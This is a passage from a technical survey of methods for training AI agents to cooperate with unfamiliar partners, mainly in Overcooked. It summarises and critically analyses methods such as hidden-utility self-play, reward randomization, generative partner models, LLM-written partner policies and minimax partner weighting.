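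Diversity did not make the partners robust in a version of STORM where players couldn't see each other. An ordinary self-play agent scored 0.98 with its training partner but only 0.16 with the most damaging rational partner found. An agent trained for diversity with Rational Policy Gradient did little better, at 0.25. Two variants that trained a single agent directly against a rational adversary did much better, with worst scores of 0.72 and 0.84.

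### The price of opponent shaping

Lauffer and colleagues report that training two partners with a cross-play penalty takes about twice as long as self-play, and that adding manipulators roughly triples that time. Training just two partners therefore takes about six times as long as self-play. The extra training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but each new partner needs its own manipulator. The gradient estimates are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games.

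The method also needs careful tuning. Manipulators often need a much higher learning rate than the partners they influence. Too much cooperative training removes that influence, and too little leaves partners unprepared for one another. Lauffer and colleagues also used a simpler learning algorithm than many other studies, because the usual one limits the size of policy updates, which might interfere with the manipulators' calculations. They have no proof that training ends with rational policies.

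The Overcooked and Hanabi experiments used populations of two and tested the partners directly, without training a separate cooperator on them or asking people to play with them. The Hanabi policies also had no memory, so they could use an earlier signal only if it was still visible. The Hanabi experiment is therefore a weak test of whether Rational Policy Gradient prevents handshakes.

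## Partners with preferences of their own: reward randomization and hidden utilities

The partners in the previous sections all learn from the game's score, sometimes with a bonus for differing from one another. But even with a score to maximize, a person may enjoy one job, avoid another or keep cooking a dish that takes too long. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that training only with score-maximizers leaves a cooperator unprepared for such partners.

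Yu and colleagues use an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato as an example. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better choice. When they trained a fictitious co-play population there, every partner cooked only onion soup. The cooperator learned to fetch onions whatever its partner did, and it ruined tomato soups by adding onions to them.

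More seeds and earlier checkpoints are unlikely to produce partners with preferences of their own. Penalizing compatibility between partners might produce a cook who uses only tomatoes, since mixed soups score nothing. But it doesn't favor a cook who fills the pots and leaves all the serving to others, because that cook is compatible with anyone willing to serve.

### Changing the payoffs to find another equilibrium

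Training with altered rewards can produce behavior that the real rewards rarely do. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, used this to find good equilibria that ordinary training misses. Their simplest example is the stag hunt, where each player has a separate payoff:

| Own payoff | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
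|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | −10 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, the advantage of stag over hare is

[4q − 10(1 − q)] − [3q + 1(1 − q)] = 12q − 11

which is positive only if q is above 11/12. Training starts each player at a random probability and moves it toward the higher payoff, so most runs end with both hunting hare. Tang and colleagues prove that at most 16 percent of runs can reach the stag equilibrium with these payoffs. If the players follow the exact gradients in small steps, their starting probabilities have to add up to more than 11/6, which happens in only 1 run out of 72.

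Reward randomization draws new payoffs, for example evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose one draw gives 0.8 when both hunt stag, 0.1 for hunting stag alone, −0.2 for hunting hare alone and −0.4 when both hunt hare. The advantage of stag is now

[0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)] − [−0.2q − 0.4(1 − q)] = 0.5 + 0.5q

which is positive for every q, so training reaches stag from any starting point. The program then returns the pair to the original game. Both now earn 4, and either would get only 3 by switching to hare, so they continue to hunt stag.

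In a quarter of the random reward draws, stag is the better choice whatever the other player does. In another quarter, training reaches stag from half of the starting points on average. Training on one draw therefore reaches stag with probability 3/8, and the chance that ten draws all fail is less than 1 percent. Ordinary training would need more than 300 restarts to be as reliable.

For larger games, Tang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of events and randomize the weights. Their algorithm, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient, trains a pair of policies with each set of weights, tests all the pairs with the original rewards, and continues training the best pair with those rewards. In one test game, two agents gain 5 points each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. With the apple reward set to zero, the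 agents learned to stand together and wait for the monster. Further training with the original rewards taught them to meet before going after it. The algorithm scored higher than all six alternatives in the comparison.

Policies trained in the altered games can also serve as partners. Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent with some of the policies from the monster game and tested it with others. With a held-out partner that tried to hunt with it, the agent averaged 20.9 joint catches. With one that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples itself. The training and test partners covered the same four styles of play, so the agent was never tested on an unfamiliar preference.

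### Giving the partner a hidden reward

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method of Yu and colleagues, builds a whole population from partners with altered rewards and never returns them to the original game. It trains each partner p with a helper h. The helper earns the game's reward R, while the partner earns a hidden reward R_w that the helper never sees. Training looks for an equilibrium, where

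J(h, p | R) ≥ J(h′, p | R) for every other helper h′, and

J(h, p | R_w) ≥ J(h, p′ | R_w) for every other partner p′

J(h, p | R) is the pair's expected return under the reward function R. If the hidden reward favors tomatoes, the helper does best by helping to make tomato soup. The program then discards the helper and keeps the partner.

Yu and colleagues prove a lemma that links human play to these rewards: for any policy that chooses its actions from the current state, some hidden reward has an equilibrium in which the partner plays exactly that policy. The proof first takes h to be a best response to p under the game's reward. It then constructs a reward that makes p optimal with h, assuming that each player also earns a bonus of α times the entropy of its action choices. The simplest such reward is

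R_w(s, a) = α · ln p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. At each state, the expected reward plus the bonus for any policy p′ equals −α · KL(p′, p). This is never above 0, and it reaches 0 only if p′ matches p.

The reward constructed in the lemma is the person's whole policy written in another form, so the lemma doesn't show that a few simple preferences can account for how people play. It would also need an infinite penalty for any action the person never takes. According to a companion theorem, training with some distribution of hidden rewards would make a cooperator nearly optimal with real people, but finding that distribution could require knowing how those people play.

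The lemma also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a person whose habits stay fixed. It covers someone who always cooks tomatoes, but not someone who stops cooking them after a teammate ruins two soups, because the kitchen can be in the same state before and after that person changes their mind.

### From random weights to a training population

In practice, HSP uses only rewards that give fixed weights to a short list of events. The table shows the weights that Yu and colleagues allow in three onion-only kitchens, along with one example set chosen from them.

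| Event | Possible weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | 0 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0 |
| Taking a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10 |
| Putting an onion into the pot | −10, 0, 10 | 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | −10 |
| The game's own reward for the order (a multiplier) | 0, 1 | 0 |

A cook with the example weights earns 30 points for filling a pot and loses 20 if it serves the soup itself. It can't add more onions until someone empties the pot, so it does best with a helper that serves. The helper earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. The cook will probably fill pots all game and never pick up a plate.

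The table allows 216 combinations of weights, and the longer list for Distant Tomato allows 34,992. HSP draws 36 at random and trains a partner for each. Different weights can lead to the same behavior, so HSP compares partners by what they do. It counts how often each event occurs when a partner plays with its helper, and divides by the highest count for that event in the population. The difference between two partners is the sum of the gaps between their scaled counts. Starting from a random partner, HSP repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference over all pairs, until it has 18 partners.

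Maximizing this total doesn't always remove duplicates. Suppose five cooks deliver 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 percent of the soups and are otherwise identical. Choosing the two that never deliver and the two that always do gives a total difference of 4, while any four that include the middle cook give 3.5. Event counts also don't capture differences in route, such as clockwise and counterclockwise travel. Ni and colleagues, who also built their Overcooked population with random reward shaping, group partners by cross-play return divided by self-play return, then train a specialist for each group. This ratio reflects a difference in route if that difference lowers the score.

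Yu and colleagues add 18 policies from MEP, three checkpoints from each of six runs, to the 18 partners with hidden rewards. They train the cooperator with all 36, drawn with equal probability. The cooperator has a recurrent network, as in fictitious co-play. It earns the game's score plus extra rewards for useful steps, such as picking up a dish. These extra rewards shrink to zero during training, except in Distant Tomato, where they fall only to half. The partners vary so much that training needs large batches. With 50 or 100 games in parallel, training became unstable and even broke down in three kitchens, so they used 300.

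They also tested different populations with a human proxy. The scores below are averages over the two player positions.

| Training population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 selected partners and 18 MEP policies | 160 | 107 |
| All 36 partners and 18 MEP policies | 139 | 84 |
| All 36 partners, no MEP policies | 158 | 97 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that duplicates harm the cooperator. But the last population contains the same duplicates as the second and did better in both kitchens, so duplicates alone can't explain the drop. The population of 54 may have been harder to learn from.

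### Results with proxies, scripts and people

When paired with human proxies, HSP did slightly better than the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages and about as well as MEP in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues consider the proxies a poor test because they cover only a narrow range of the ways people in the recordings divided cooking and serving.

The differences were much larger with scripted partners. In Distant Tomato, with a partner that only put tomatoes into pots, HSP's cooperator scored 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for fictitious co-play, MEP and TrajeDi. In Counter Circuit, with a partner that kept leaving onions on counters, HSP's cooperator scored 108, compared with 64 to 89 for the other three. Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts differed from all of HSP's training partners. Still, most of the scripted partners have a simple preference for one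 or two events, and HSP's weights are meant to produce that kind of partner.

For the human test, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with the four agents and ranked them. They then played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down to roughly human speed. All four agents scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages, and the average scores in the other kitchens were:

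| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders (three recipes, three pots) | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

If a soup is worth 20 points, HSP's gains amount to one extra soup per game in Counter Circuit and three in Many Orders. In Counter Circuit, its cooperator passed onions over the central counter more often than cooperators trained with other methods. In Many Orders, it took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, while the others mostly ignored that pot and took 1.3 to 2.0. Neither habit depends on a person having an unusual preference. Training partners that did only part of the job may simply have given the cooperator practice at doing the rest.

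HSP had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, though the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between games. It scored 340 with people who preferred onions, close to the best result of 344, so the other games must have lowered its average. HSP was also the only cooperator that added tomatoes to a pot of tomatoes. It may have scored lower because it helped people make the slower tomato soup they wanted, while the other agents kept using onions and pushed people toward the faster onion soup.

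Yu and colleagues anticipated this problem and treated people's opinions as the more fundamental measure. In the free-play stage, people strongly preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP above it. These rankings are weak evidence at most, because each kitchen had only 12 people.

### Varying the rewards that help agents learn

Partners can have different rewards without having different preferences. When the real reward is sparse, such as points only for a finished soup, designers often add small rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Two teams may shape rewards differently for the same task, so Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, train agents to cooperate with partners from other teams.

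They use six shaping rewards in Overcooked, such as points for putting food into a pot or standing near a finished soup, with weights from 0 to 10. For each of ten sets of weights, they train a TrajeDi population and its cooperator. The ten cooperators then vote on every action. Powell and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the weights:

- Random choice draws every weight independently.
- A stratified grid divides each weight's range into ten bands and uses every band once.
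- A small neural network, trained on 41 earlier results, predicts the scores of 1,000 random sets, and the researchers keep the best.
- A language model sees the same 41 results and proposes ten sets that should be both varied and successful.

The test partners were ordinary agents trained with randomly chosen shaping weights. The table gives the average task reward in three kitchens.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
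|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi cooperator | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten TrajeDi cooperators, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten, neural network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| HSP | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

The grid and the neural network scored 62 to 119 percent higher than ten cooperators with identical weights. Voting by itself also more than tripled the score in Random3. This makes HSP's low scores hard to interpret, because its single cooperator was compared with groups of ten. It did about as well as the single TrajeDi cooperator.

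More variety in the weights didn't reliably lead to better results. The neural network's weights varied the least but produced the best score in two kitchens, probably because the network selected weights that had produced good players before. Random weights varied the most, but three of the ten sets in Random3 led to very poor policies. The test partners also came from random reward shaping, and no people took part. None of the weights could be negative, so training never penalized agents for doing a job.

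### The choices left to the designer

HSP's weights can be negative, but many combinations are of little use. In the onion-only kitchens, 16 of the 216 combinations reward nothing, so the partner has no reason to work. Others reward taking onions but penalize putting them into pots, which could produce a partner that covers the counters with onions. In Distant Tomato, half of the combinations give the partner 10 points for ruining a good soup, which directly encourages sabotage. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds test partners in a similar way, but it always includes the game's reward to discourage sabotage, and it limits how many events can have nonzero weights.

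Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game and that training the partners takes a lot of computation. The choice of events also determines which preferences the partners can have. HSP's events cover objects and deliveries, but not where a cook walks or how long it waits. The weights on these events can't directly reward a preference for always keeping to the right in a corridor, so the population includes a partner who does this only if training happens to produce one.

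## Generating new partners with learned models and language models

HSP, like the methods before it, ends with a list of policies, and the cooperator never trains with anyone who isn't on the list. But if cooks differ in just ten yes-or-no habits, there are already 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of cook, far too many to train one at a time. A generator replaces the list with a single model whose behavior depends on a code z, which can be a category or a short list of numbers and stays fixed for an episode. If p_z is the policy that results from code z, the cooperator c now maximizes

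E_z[J(c, p_z)]

where E_z is the average over randomly drawn codes. Once the model exists, a new partner costs only a new draw of z.

### One network, eight behaviors

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) puts a whole population of partners into one network. The partners are simulated household robots that set a table, tidy a house or put away groceries, using only depth cameras and a few position readings. Learning to interpret camera images takes a large network and a lot of practice, so training a separate network for each partner would require much more computation. The paper's method, Behavior Diversity Play, trains one network with a code that takes one of eight values, one for each partner. The population is still finite, but its members share what they learn about seeing and moving.

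At the start of an episode, the program draws a code for each robot, z₁ and z₂. The network then maximizes

J(p_z₁, p_z₂) + α · [average of ln q(z | τ) + entropy of the actions]

where q is the discriminator, a second network that learns to predict a robot's code from its recent positions and actions. The term ln q(z | τ) is 0 when the discriminator is certain and correct, and −ln 8, about −2.1, when it can only guess. If the discriminator is as good as possible, adding ln 8 to the average gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from TrajeDi, computed from the discriminator's inputs instead of from action probabilities alone.

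Szot and colleagues chose these inputs because different actions can lead to the same result. But positions can also differ without changing the result, like the two paths to East in the meeting game. As with TrajeDi, the objective favors such differences, in this case because any two codes may have to play together. Every pair scores 10 over ten rounds if all eight codes go East by different paths, but the average is only 5 if four go East and four go West. The method is therefore better suited to household tasks, where partners mostly differ in which object they fetch first and one robot can do everything if necessary.

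In those tasks, it worked better than the alternatives. With eleven unseen partners, its cooperator completed 46 percent of table-setting episodes, 67 percent of tidying episodes and 76 percent of grocery episodes. The best results from self-play, randomly paired training, fictitious co-play and TrajeDi were 38, 64 and 56 percent. Szot and colleagues then removed parts of the method in the table-setting task:

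| Partner population | Success with training partners | Success with unseen partners |
|---|---|---|
| One network with codes and a discriminator | 75% | 46% |
| One network with codes, no discriminator | 77% | 23% |
| Separate networks with a discriminator | 39% | 27% |
| Separate networks, no discriminator | 47% | 30% |

Without the discriminator, nothing forced the network to use the code, and success with unseen partners fell by half. But adding a discriminator to separate networks didn't help, perhaps because each network received less training. These results are averages over three seeds, with uncertainties of several points.

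### Learning a space of partners from recordings

Behavior Diversity Play has to train its partners from scratch. GAMMA, the method of Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead learns from recordings of partners that already exist. It can use any population, and it can also learn from recordings of people. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data into codes and reconstruct the data from them:

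1. The program pairs the members of a population with one another and records 100,000 games.
2. An encoder takes a stretch of up to 100 steps from a recording and produces a probability distribution over codes. Each code is a list of 16 numbers, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space.
3. A decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution, together with what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action.
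4. After training, the program discards the encoder and freezes the decoder. At the start of each episode it draws a code at random, and the decoder then plays as the cooperator's partner.

The two networks learn together by maximizing

E[Σₜ ln d(aₜ | z, history)] − β · KL(e(z | τ), N(0, I))

where e is the encoder, d is the decoder and N(0, I) is a bell curve centered on zero in each of the 16 dimensions. The first term is high when the decoder predicts the recorded actions well, which it can do only if the code describes how this player differs from others. The second term pulls the codes toward the bell curve, because the codes in the last step come from that curve. Without this pull, random draws could land far from anything the decoder had learned to handle.

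The decoder only imitates the partners in the recordings, but the cooperator learns through ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can play better than they do. The recordings also pair everyone with everyone, so with eight partners, seven games in eight show players who did not train together. The decoder's training data therefore includes how partners behave after a mismatch, which self-play recordings lack.

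### GAMMA with and without real players

Liang and colleagues applied the generator to three populations: 24 policies from eight fictitious co-play runs, a MEP population and eight CoMeDi partners. For each population, they trained one cooperator directly with the partners and another with the generator. When paired with a human proxy, the cooperator trained with the generator did as well as the other or better in all six kitchens. The gap was largest in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a new version of Counter Circuit where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

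They then recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games in these two kitchens. The table shows the average scores.

| Population | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generator | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

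The generator raised the average in all six comparisons, and five of the gains were statistically significant. The exception was MEP's 5-point gain in Counter Circuit, which may well be due to chance (p = 0.64). Fictitious co-play gained the most, but it also had the most room for improvement, with eight runs instead of the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used.

The choice of population mattered at least as much as the generator. In Counter Circuit, MEP without a generator scored higher than either of the other populations did with a generator. In Multi-strategy Counter, adding a generator to fictitious co-play raised its score only to the level of MEP without one.

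People's comments matched the scores. One player noticed that the generator-trained agent began putting onions on the counter after the player did, while others said the plain fictitious co-play agent got in the way. CoMeDi's agent was an exception in Counter Circuit, where people rated it highly even though it was trained without a generator.

### The missing tomatoes

CoMeDi's scores were low in Multi-strategy Counter because none of its eight partners had learned a strategy that used tomatoes. The generator trained on their games therefore produced no partners that used tomatoes either, and neither cooperator learned to work with one. Fictitious co-play failed in the same way in Distant Tomato.

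This gap is surprising because CoMeDi looks for incompatible partners, such as onion and tomato cooks. Liang and colleagues explain that the two strategies together can put the kitchen into an unrecoverable state, which CoMeDi's objective disfavors. The objective uses mixed-play, which rewards a new pair for what it earns after taking over a game that it and an earlier pair began together.

Suppose a pair earns S points in a full game and about S/2 after taking over. Suppose also that mixing onion and tomato cooks always ruins the pots for good. With the weights that Sarkar and colleagues suggest, α = 0.5 and β = 1, a new pair's total is:

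| New pair | Self-play | Penalty for cross-play | After mixed-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first onion pair | S | 0.5S | 0.5S | S |
| Makes onion soup by an incompatible routine | S | 0 | 0.5S | 1.5S |
| Makes tomato soup | S | 0 | 0 | S |

A new partner that makes tomato soup scores no better than a copy of an existing partner, and worse than one that makes onion soup in a different way. Mixed-play doesn't distinguish between a partner that can't continue because the kitchen is ruined and one that refuses to continue.

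The generator raised CoMeDi's score with people from 27.1 to 34.7, so it made better use of the onion strategies in that population, but the same kind of generator reached 88.3 with the MEP population. Liang and colleagues summarize the problem as "garbage in, garbage out," though CoMeDi's partners were limited more by making only one recipe than by playing badly.

### New conventions or blends

The tomato case raises the question of what a generator adds to the partners it learned from. Liang and colleagues say that it can interpolate between known strategies and combine parts of them into new ones. The meeting game helps to separate these two claims.

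Suppose the recordings contain one partner that always goes East and one that always goes West. A code halfway between them might produce a player that chooses between East and West at random every round. Because the decoder also takes the player's past moves into account, the code might instead produce a player that chooses at random once and then repeats that choice, which makes it the same as one of the original partners. Neither player goes North, because an average of two policies gives no probability to an action that neither policy takes. A neural network doesn't average exactly, so it may sometimes produce a move North, but nothing in training teaches it to do so consistently.

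The model can also create new partners by combining habits from different recorded ones. Suppose that in Coordination Ring one recorded cook walks clockwise and uses the left pot, and another walks counterclockwise and uses the right pot. If the code stores direction and pot separately, some draws will produce a clockwise cook who uses the right pot, and a cooperator might need a new routine to work with this partner. With ten such habits, each with two options, a model trained on a few dozen recorded cooks could in principle generate all 1,024 combinations. But the training objective rewards only accurate prediction and codes close to the bell curve, so it doesn't guarantee that the code will separate habits this way.

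Liang and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders to a divergence of about 32 between a recording's codes and the bell curve from which new codes are drawn. By a rough estimate, a recording's codes then occupy only one part in e³², or about 80 trillion, of the probability that random draws cover, so nearly every partner the cooperator meets has a code that lies between recorded ones. But identifying one of 24 partners takes a divergence of only ln 24, about 3.2. Most of the code may describe details of a particular game, such as where a cook was standing, so a new code doesn't necessarily produce a new strategy.

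The evidence that generated partners cover more strategies is that they spread over a larger area than the original partners on a two-dimensional map of codes. That area does not measure how many different responses the partners require. Higher scores with people are not conclusive either, since they could come from new combinations or from practice with more varied timing and skill. No experiment in the study separated these explanations.

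### Grouping the codes into strategies

TALENTS, the method of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), starts with a similar autoencoder but sorts the latent space into clusters, using the number of clusters that best separates the recorded codes. In each training episode, the program picks a cluster, favoring those the cooperator does worse with, and draws a partner's code from it. The cooperator is also given the cluster's identity, so it can learn a different response to each cluster. With a new partner, the cooperator keeps a running estimate of which cluster best predicts that partner's actions. The estimate always retains a little uncertainty so that it can shift if the partner changes strategy.

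The study compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a cooperator trained directly with the population, in Overcooked kitchens with two recipes and time limits on orders. In the next table, the population is 24 partners with randomly weighted rewards, and the test partners are 12 held-out policies of the same kind.

| Kitchen | Direct training | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 470 | 574 | 842 |
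| Hallway | 454 | 513 | 643 |
| Ring | 640 | 388 | 648 |
| Forced Coordination | 79 | 48 | 57 |

In Ring, training with partners drawn by plain sampling from the generator worked much worse than training with the original partners, which suggests that imitation can lose something important. This did not happen in Ring with fictitious co-play or MEP populations. Where it did happen, the test partners closely resembled the original population, which favors training with that population directly.

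Forced Coordination was a problem for both generators. Direct training had the highest average on this layout with all three populations, and its lead was statistically significant in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, an earlier version of the work. The cooks depend on each other in this layout, so an unskilled generated partner leaves the cooperator with almost no reward to learn from. Choosing difficult partners more often makes this worse.

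In a study with 119 people and three of the kitchens, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. People also rated it significantly more fluent and trustworthy than the directly trained agent. Because TALENTS adds clusters, partner information and inference during play together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better training partners. The researchers acknowledge that TALENTS can only truly generalize to partners who behave like those in the recordings.

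### Partners written by a language model

PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues published in 2026, generates partners from a written description of the game, so it needs no existing population or recordings. A language model proposes ways to play, such as specializing in carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each one. In a cooking game, the description would mention tomatoes even if all existing partners cooked only onions, whereas a model trained only on those partners would have no information about tomatoes.

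To get varied proposals, PopGen asks for about twice as many behaviors as it needs and has the model attach a probability to each, which encourages less typical answers. A second request merges the candidates into the best set. Teiletche and colleagues measure the set's diversity by turning each description into a list of numbers e of length 1 that represents its meaning, and averaging the distance

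√(2 · (1 − eⱼ · eₖ))

over all pairs. A separate language model scores quality out of 15, based on whether a behavior is realistic, relevant and specific. Sets of 30 behaviors had an average distance of 0.73 and a quality of 12.7. When the model wrote each description without seeing the others, quality rose to 14.5 but the average distance fell to 0.45, because the model kept returning to similar ideas.

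A description is useful only if the partner actually follows it, so the second stage checks each program in play:

1. The language model writes the policy as a short Python function.
2. The program plays several games with a fixed scripted teammate, from different starting positions.
3. A model that can interpret images judges whether each game matches the description. The share of games that match is the policy's adherence.
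4. If adherence is too low, an advisor model explains what went wrong and the language model tries again. After the last attempt, PopGen keeps the best version.

In one case, the first program for Level-Based Foraging had north and south reversed. After the advisor's feedback, the next version fixed this and also stood next to the food its teammate was approaching. With up to five attempts, the average share of games from new starting positions that matched the description rose from 57 to 66 percent.

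Teiletche and colleagues also had the language model write reward functions and trained partners on them with reinforcement learning, as the earlier method SemDiv does. These partners' average adherence was only 43 percent, and the resulting cooperators scored lower in all four test environments. Writing a policy as code took about 8 seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train one from a reward function.

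### Scripted partners in four environments

The four environments were a game of meeting at one of four landmarks, Level-Based Foraging, an Overcooked kitchen and Predator-Prey, in which two agents can catch rabbits alone or stags together. The researchers wrote four test partners for each by hand and never showed them to the language models. Every population had four partners, except for fictitious co-play, which had three checkpoints from each of four runs. These are the average rewards with the test partners:

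| Environment | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | Fictitious co-play | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.59 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| Overcooked | 121 | 86 | 34 | 41 | 63 |

PopGen had the highest average everywhere, but its lead over CoMeDi in Overcooked and the landmark game was small compared with the variation between runs. The study did not include GAMMA. Training in Overcooked was also short, at 4 million steps per cooperator compared with 100 million in the study by Liang and colleagues, so the other methods may have had too little training to reach their best performance.

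The Overcooked average hides large differences between partners:

| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

PopGen leads only because of the first partner. Without that partner, CoMeDi would average 88 and PopGen 47. CoMeDi's cooperator was good at loading pots, so it worked well with partners that served. PopGen's cooperator adapted as a designer would want, loading for partners that served and serving for partners that loaded, but it was worse at loading. Each of the four partners also has a role that can be described in a sentence, so the test may favor a method that starts from sentences.

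Teiletche and colleagues also report each cooperator's worst-case score, which is its score with the test partner it handled worst. In Overcooked, PopGen averaged 31.2 with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, CoMeDi averaged 11.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and fictitious co-play scored 0.0 every time. If scores cannot be negative, at least one PopGen run must have scored above 80, and the other four must have averaged less than 19. The standard error of PopGen's average is 44.6/√5, or about 20, which is as large as its lead over CoMeDi. PopGen can therefore sometimes produce a cooperator that copes with all four test partners, which fictitious co-play never did, but five runs are too few to establish that its average worst-case score is better than CoMeDi's.

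CoMeDi's steady 11.2 isn't a success either, because the partner that only loads onions earns about that much by itself. It earned 12 points with cooperators that added no onions, never started the pot and served nothing. A designer could generate several PopGen populations and keep the best cooperator, but choosing it would require test partners that resemble those it will eventually work with.

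### The fourth partner

Teiletche and colleagues measured the effect of population size by training Overcooked cooperators with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct PopGen partners. They added copies to bring every pool up to eight partners, so that the amount of training stayed the same, and generated five new populations for each size.

Every cooperator trained with only one or two distinct partners failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average reward by 34 percent, and further partners made little difference. These results are consistent with the kitchen having only a few jobs. If there are two training partners, both may load onions, so the cooperator never has to load them itself. Each additional partner makes this less likely.

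The diversity score also rose, from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, and then leveled off. Teiletche and colleagues take this as a sign that the first few behaviors already cover most of the kitchen. But if the score includes the copies, it would level off even if the eighth behavior were as new as the second. Suppose all distinct descriptions are 0.6 apart, close to the average that the researchers measured for Overcooked, while copies are 0 apart. In a pool of eight, the average distance is then 0.34 with two distinct partners, 0.51 with four and 0.60 with eight. The plateau in reward is therefore better evidence that four partners were enough for these tests.

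PopGen generates all its behaviors before the cooperator starts to learn, so it can't take the cooperator's mistakes into account. Teiletche and colleagues suggest generating behaviors during training instead, aimed at the cooperator's current weaknesses. Similarly, a program can search a learned latent space for codes that produce partners the cooperator handles badly.

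## Choosing and creating partners by regret

Training can use the cooperator's mistakes without creating any new partners. The simplest approach keeps the pool fixed and draws its difficult members more often. Zhao and colleagues added this to MEP as prioritized sampling. Their program ranks the K partners by the cooperator's average score with them, giving rank K to the partner with the lowest score and rank 1 to the one with the highest. It then draws partner k with probability

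rank(k)^b / [rank(1)^b + … + rank(K)^b]

where the exponent b controls the emphasis on difficult partners. With three partners and b = 1, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With b = 3 they are 75, 22 and 3 percent, so the cooperator spends most of its time with its worst partner. Only the order of the scores counts. A partner that scores one point below the next gets as much extra practice as one that scores a hundred points below.

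### Training for the worst mixture of partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, make the probabilities part of the training problem. Their minimax-Bayes approach looks for the cooperator c that solves

max over c of min over w of [w₁ · J(c, p₁) + … + w_K · J(c, p_K)]

where the weights w are the probabilities of drawing each partner. For any given cooperator, the lowest average comes from putting all the weight on its worst partner. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest worst-case score that any policy can reach with this pool.

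Suppose the ten-round meeting game has two possible partners, one that always goes East and one that always goes West. A cooperator that starts at East and then copies its partner scores 10 with the first and 9 with the second. One that chooses its first move by coin toss and then copies its partner averages 9.5 with each. Ordinary training that draws both partners equally often does not favor either policy, since both average 9.5 overall. The worst-case objective favors the coin toss because its lower average across the two partners is 9.5 rather than 9.

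The program adjusts the weights and the cooperator together. In each round, it estimates the cooperator's score with every partner, moves some probability toward the partners with low scores, and updates the cooperator by training it on the current mixture. It stops after a set number of rounds. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues had the program pick a partner at random 5 percent of the time to keep its score estimates up to date.

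The guarantee covers only the training pool. Villin and colleagues extend it to new partners that closely resemble a training partner, but the extension is weak. If the action probabilities of the two differ by less than ε in total in every situation, the worst-case score can still fall by up to

ε · T² · r / 2

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step. In the meeting game this is 50ε. Moving 10 percent of a partner's choices from East to North gives a difference of 0.2, which already allows a loss of all 10 points.

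### Why a low score is a poor guide

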